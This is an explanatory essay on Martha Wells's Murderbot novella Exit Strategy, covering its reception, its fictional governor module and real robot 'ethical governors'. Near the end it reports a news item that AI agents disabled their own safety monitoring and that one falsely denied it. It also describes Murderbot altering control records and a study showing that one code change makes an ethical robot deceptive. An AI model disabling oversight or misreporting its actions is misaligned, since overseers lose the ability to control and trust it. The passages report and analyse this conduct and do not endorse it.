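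In a Strange Horizons review of the television series, Amritesh argues that freedom also depends on what other people are willing to recognise. The review compares the book and television versions of the scene in which Murderbot, about to lose control of itself, demands that the humans kill it. The reader experiences the book's version only through Murderbot's failing mind, while on screen the whole team refuses because they won't treat it as disposable. Amritesh concludes that you must constantly defend a freedom you have hacked for yourself, but can simply assume one that others grant you.

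*Exit Strategy* supports much of this. Murderbot survives because two people come back to open a gate, and it can rest on Preservation because people there have agreed to let it. But recognition can't be all there is to autonomy. Murderbot made its own decisions for years while every human around it took it for equipment, and it decided to rescue Mensah before anyone knew about the decision. Without other people's recognition, though, it couldn't live openly or count on being alive a month later.

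### Awards, reviews and television

*Exit Strategy* and *Rogue Protocol* both received enough nominations to reach the 2019 Hugo Award ballot for best novella, but Wells declined for both, according to the detailed results in From the Heart of Europe's *2019 Hugos in detail, and reflections on the viability of Best Fanzine*. She would have had to withdraw one of them anyway, under a rule limiting how many places one author can take. *Artificial Condition* stayed on the ballot and won with 1,163 votes. *Exit Strategy* is sometimes mistakenly listed as a finalist.

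Reviewers mostly liked *Exit Strategy*. The reviewer at Kara.Reviews had been less enthusiastic about the earlier novellas, but thought the fights here were much better than those in *Rogue Protocol* because Murderbot is desperate and might really die. Bourke called it a kind and hopeful story about, among other things, autonomy and trust.

Sharper criticism came later, in reviews of *Platform Decay*, and some of it suggests that *Exit Strategy* may have resolved too much. A three-star review, *Platform Decay (The Murderbot Diaries #8), by Martha Wells*, complains that every mission in the early books was also self-exploration, whereas the new book hurries back to "movement and threat". Open Letters Review's *Platform Decay by Martha Wells* finds the jokes enjoyable but says Murderbot's life never feels in danger. Cannonball Read (2026) calls the plot run of the mill, and Theory-Practice's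 *Platform Decay (2026) by Martha Wells* gives the verdict "Decaying". In 2018 Murderbot didn't know whether it had friends or could bear to have them. Now that it knows, that tension is harder to create, although the newly freed SecUnits may give Wells another way to do it.

Apple TV's *Murderbot*, starring Alexander Skarsgård, hasn't reached the rescue yet. Its ten-episode first season, which began in 2025, adapts only *All Systems Red* and ends, as the book does, with Murderbot leaving Mensah. Brett's *Review of Murderbot* praises the season as a study of freedom and its obligations, and discloses that Brett is a friend of Wells and the archivist of her papers. *The Cast of 'Murderbot' Season 2 Is Ridiculously Stacked* (Eddy, 2026) listed a large new cast in August 2026, and *AppleTV Sci-fi Hit Announces Production on Season 2* (Walton, 2026) reported the start of production a few days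 later. Apple hasn't announced a release date, but *Hitowy serial science fiction od Apple TV z terminem premiery drugiego sezonu* (Krajewski, 2026) reports that one of the new actors let slip that the second season should arrive in summer 2027.

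## The governor module and real AI, 2021 to 2026

Engineers were building governors for robots years before Wells invented one for Murderbot. In 2009 Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech described an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, a separate component that checks the machine's planned actions against a set of rules and can block them. In *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, Slocombe and Dennis compare such devices with the module in the novellas. Wells never explains exactly how hers works, so they infer its design from the scenes where it matters.

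### How the fictional module works

A governor module could either permit only the actions on a list or prohibit only the actions on a list. Slocombe and Dennis think Wells's module works by prohibition. Their evidence comes from Ganaka Pit, the mine where malware drove Murderbot to kill its clients. Four ComfortUnits there, with no orders to act, went to reset the infected security system by hand and died trying to save whoever was left. A list of permitted actions probably wouldn't have included that. The prohibitions must be extensive, though. In the short story *Compulsory* (2018), Murderbot says that something else had controlled 93 per cent of its behaviour for its entire existence.

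The module also has to sit somewhere in the machine's thinking, either before the decision-making or beside it. A module placed before it would remove forbidden options before the machine could weigh them, which would take a lot of processing and produce a mind that could think only permitted thoughts. A module placed beside it would approve or veto whatever plans the machine came up with. This needs less processing, but a separate part is easier to hack. Murderbot's mind went on working after it disabled its module, so Wells's module evidently sits beside the decision-making. Slocombe and Dennis find it odd that the module allowed this. The module apparently didn't treat its own removal as forbidden, and Murderbot already needed some freedom to notice what was restricting it and get rid of it.

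They then divide an action into stages. A machine conceives of an action when it is a possible solution, desires it when it is the preferred solution, and then performs it. In *Artificial Condition*, the captive ComfortUnit wants to kill its owner, Tlacey, while its module is working. Tlacey knows this but keeps the ComfortUnit because she is confident that it can't act on the wish. The module therefore leaves thoughts and desires alone and blocks the performance. The ComfortUnit can still pursue the same result indirectly. It hides the words "Please help me" in malware it sends to Murderbot, and asking a rogue SecUnit for help could easily end in Tlacey's death.

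Two passages in *Exit Strategy* don't quite agree on whether governor modules prevent SecUnits from hacking or punish them for it. In one, the modules "wouldn't let the SecUnits hack systems" or look for Murderbot's hacks without human direction. In the other, SecUnits "could try, but their governor module would punish them". Slocombe and Dennis quote both passages without choosing between them. Other evidence favours punishment. In *All Systems Red*, a SecUnit could be rude to a client and suffer for it afterwards, and one that strayed more than a hundred metres from all its clients would be fried. In *Sci-fi author Martha Wells, author of the Murderbot series*, an essay for the New Scientist Book Club, Wells describes modules that punish disobedience "with pain or death".

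If the module works mainly by punishment, it can control only something that feels pain or wants to go on living. It wouldn't work on a robot that feels nothing, so a real governor has to block the action directly.

### Whose rules the module enforces

In the first of the two passages, a SecUnit may hack other systems once a human tells it to. The module therefore forbids hacking only when no human has authorized it.

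GrayCris uses constructs to murder people who threaten its profits, and the constructs' governor modules don't prevent it. Slocombe and Dennis conclude that a module contains the rules one party has imposed on another, which aren't necessarily a universal set of ethics.

Obedience can also mean letting someone die. In *Compulsory*, a worker called Sekai falls into a mine shaft, and the control system orders Murderbot to stay where it is because a safety bot is on the way. The bot is 200 metres above them and would find only her burnt remains. Murderbot jumps in and saves her, then alters the control system's records to show that the system ordered the rescue. A SecUnit with a working governor module would have been punished for disobeying.

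Slocombe and Dennis also suggest that the modules must involve something like Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. They infer this from the constructs' inability to do direct harm. Their own point about GrayCris counts against this suggestion. Tlacey is safe from her ComfortUnit because she owns it. If she owned a SecUnit and sent it to kill a rival, its module would not stop it.

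### Governors in real robots

Arkin's governor was at least meant to be ethical, and *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) explains how it worked. When the targeting system proposed a lethal action, the governor intercepted it, gathered information about the situation and put that information into logical form. It then compared this with prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the action broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet, the governor vetoed it. Otherwise, the governor searched for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

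Arkin hoped that such robots would behave better than human soldiers, who can become violent under stress. But even a governor with excellent rules will approve an attack on a bus if the system has labelled the bus a tank. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone could make sure that a war robot classifies situations correctly. Arkin's group had already acknowledged this difficulty, calling accurate target discrimination "a major assumption" of the research.

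Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a different kind of governor. Its robot simulates its possible actions and predicts how each would affect any human nearby. If the human will be equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot carries on with its task. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least unsafe for the human. Arkin's governor could only veto or adjust a proposed action, but Winfield's robot can leave its task to intercept someone walking towards danger. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, a 2024 paper, describes a similar setup in which the robot's planner suggests points where it could intercept the person. Under Asimov's First Law, the best point is the one that keeps the person furthest from the danger.

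A separate governor is attractive because engineers can keep it simple even when the rest of the system is too complicated to analyse. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) proved in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that their agent never carries out a plan it predicts will be unethical unless no ethical plan is available. The proof covers the agent's choice among predicted outcomes, but those predictions can be wrong.

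Simplicity also makes a governor easy to subvert. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with two small humanoid robots, one standing in for a human. The human had to walk to one of two buttons, without knowing which was correct. The other robot knew, and could do nothing, walk to either button or point at either button. It predicted where both of them would end up after each of these five actions and scored each final position by its distance, d, from the wrong button:

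q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The score is close to 1 far from the wrong button and falls towards 0 near it. The ethical robot chose the action with the highest score for the human, and waved its arms to point out the right button when the human was going to the wrong one. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed a single line of code so that the robot used its own score instead. It went straight to the correct button and ignored the human. When they changed the line again to use the negative of the human's score, the robot waited for the human to head for the correct button and then pointed to the other one, though it gained nothing by doing so. All three robots could predict what a person would do equally well, and the helpful one needed that ability as much as the malicious one.

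Slocombe and Dennis describe the danger as a single point of failure, because whoever controls the ethical module controls the ethics of the whole machine. The combat override module in *All Systems Red*, which makes a SecUnit what Murderbot calls a "gun puppet", is closer to what Vanderelst and Winfield feared than Murderbot's more famous hack, in which the machine freed itself. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot check its rules with a secure server, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that the remedy had to come from law, which in the Corporation Rim favors the owners.

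### Mensah's abduction under three designs

An example with invented numbers helps show the difference between these designs. Suppose that a SecUnit on HaveRatton Station learns, as Murderbot did, that GrayCris has abducted Mensah.

An obedience module makes a SecUnit's actions depend on its owner. A SecUnit owned by the company may want to help the prisoner, but it can't hack its way past the weapons scanners until it's ordered to. If GrayCris owns the SecUnit, the module will keep it guarding her.

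Under Winfield's rule, the SecUnit compares outcomes. Suppose the danger to Mensah is 9 out of 10 if it stays away and 4 if it attempts a rescue. Under the rule, it should attempt the rescue. But a rescue also involves Pin-Lee, Ratthi and Gurathin, who have to face her kidnappers with a forged payment. Suppose this raises the danger to each of them from 2 to 5. The total danger to the four humans is then 15 if the SecUnit stays away and 19 if it goes, so it should stay away. If it considers only whoever is in most danger, the figures are 9 and 5, so it should go. The published rule refers to "the human", so somebody would have to decide how to extend it to several people and whether to count the hotel guards, who are also human.

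With no module, whether a SecUnit goes to rescue Mensah depends on the SecUnit. Murderbot goes, but the Combat SecUnit it meets at the port might have stayed to kill Murderbot. An engineer choosing in advance would have good reason to prefer Winfield's rule, the only one of the three designs that makes Mensah's safety the aim. But a SecUnit that followed the rule would have to protect her whether or not it liked her, so Mensah couldn't tell from the rescue whether it was her friend.

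### Wells on slavery and chatbots

Wells gave her own account of what the module is for in the 2024 Jack Williamson Lecture at Eastern New Mexico University. She later posted the text, as Liptak reported in *Read this fantastic lecture by Murderbot author Martha Wells*. She said many readers had taken *All Systems Red* for a cute robot story, when she thought she was writing about "slavery and personhood and bodily autonomy". In another passage, which Grossberg quotes, she recalled a reviewer of *Artificial Condition*, the book with the enslaved ComfortUnit, who wondered why Murderbot was so wary of humans when they were all so nice to it.

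Wells traced the argument back to *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play about artificial workers who revolt against the humans they serve. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Robots*, the play introduced the word "robot", which comes from the Czech for statute labour. Čapek's robots are artificial people of organic origin, so they resemble Wells's constructs more than metal machines. Wells said that Čapek plainly opposed enslaving sentient beings, and she found it interesting how many later stories assume that humans may force a being to serve them if they created it for that purpose. Those stories often end with the machine objecting, going on a rampage and being defeated.

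Freethought Blogs' *You've all read the Murderbot series, I presume?* (2024) reproduces a comment by the novelist Ann Leckie that Wells quoted in the lecture. Leckie argues that AI takeover stories are essentially slave revolts with the slaves as villains, and that they teach people to see real oppressed groups as a threat to everyone's existence. In her New Scientist essay, Wells writes that humans in the Rim expect rogue SecUnits to kill mainly out of guilt, because they know how angry they would be if they were treated the same way.

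Guilt explains a good deal about the Rim, but it isn't the only reason to fear a SecUnit. Ephraim, the councillor in *Home*, has never enslaved anyone and fears Murderbot anyway. A commenter at Freethought Blogs makes a similar point about real machines, which could do great harm without any grievance. He argues that the more likely disaster is an AI that carries out a badly specified task very efficiently, using up a huge share of the world's resources to make something stupid.

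In July 2025 Wells told Scientific American that Murderbot is a machine intelligence and ChatGPT is not. She called the term "artificial intelligence" a marketing tool for systems that match patterns in words, and thought real AI was probably "years and years and years away". She called talking to language models a waste of time. In the New Scientist essay she wrote that they were no more sentient than a coffee cup and much less useful, except for producing spam.

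Those remarks combine a claim about sentience with a claim about competence. Wells defines machine intelligence by sentience, and nothing that AI has done since proves her wrong by that definition, because skill alone doesn't show that a system feels anything. Her low opinion of AI's competence has held up poorly. In the month of the interview, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Both scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, and models have become much more capable since.

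Competent systems can also cause trouble whether or not they feel anything. In October 2026 the ABC News article *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. This is a little like Murderbot hacking its governor module and hiding it, but the resemblance isn't evidence that the agents wanted to be free. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

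The post at Freethought Blogs has a good example of how easily people attribute motives to software. The program that created the battles in the *Lord of the Rings* films had to be adjusted because its digital soldiers kept running away. According to a commenter, each soldier could follow the one ahead or head for open space, so those at the edge of the crowd, who found the most space behind them, ran that way and others followed. Someone watching could easily think the program had decided that fighting was wrong.

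Leckie's argument therefore applies only if the machine is sentient. Restricting a chatbot that feels nothing doesn't enslave anyone, though it may still be necessary for safety. If a later system did have feelings, the same restrictions might amount to a governor module. Murderbot is sentient and highly competent, so the novella can't help anyone decide whether a real system is sentient.

### What the novella can show about real systems

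Murderbot is also a poor analogy for a language model because part of its brain is human. Wells told Scientific American that Murderbot has anxiety and depression because of its neural tissue, and that ART, which has no such tissue, has neither. Slocombe and Dennis suggest that Murderbot may be an enslaved cyborg taught to think of itself as a machine, rather than an AI.

The larger problem is that Wells decided what Murderbot would do with its freedom. She could have had it murder everyone on the survey team, and that would have been equally weak evidence about real machines. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, show how misleading fiction would be as a forecast. They had a language model recall decisions made by robots and AIs in 824 works, most of them science fiction, and asked people which choices were acceptable in a sample of 51 situations. The fictional machines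 had chosen acceptably only 21.2 per cent of the time, while a real model given the same dilemmas did so 79.4 per cent of the time, or 95.8 per cent with a set of written rules. The model recalled the plots from memory and got at least one wrong. In its version of *The Terminator*, Skynet launches its missiles to preserve life on the planet. Even with perfect summaries, the fictional machines would score low, mostly because writers need something to go wrong.

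A story can still help people think clearly about a design before anyone builds it. The Modern War Institute at West Point interviewed Wells for its podcast because it thought the series could help soldiers think about robots and AI on the battlefield. A good place for them to start would be GrayCris's SecUnits, which are the most dangerous machines in the books even though they are under complete control and do exactly what their owner wants.

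Developers now try to shape what a model is inclined to do as well as what it is allowed to do. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training older Claude models on stories of AIs behaving well helped improve their behaviour. Training them directly on cases like those in one test raised their scores on that test but not in separate audits. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Murderbot works around the rules for most of *Exit Strategy*, and a SecUnit that followed Microsoft's code would have left Mensah with her kidnappers unless someone authorised a rescue. The restriction is still reasonable for a system whose motives nobody can check. Murderbot tells readers why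 it breaks the rules, but the station's security staff could see only an armed rogue in their port.
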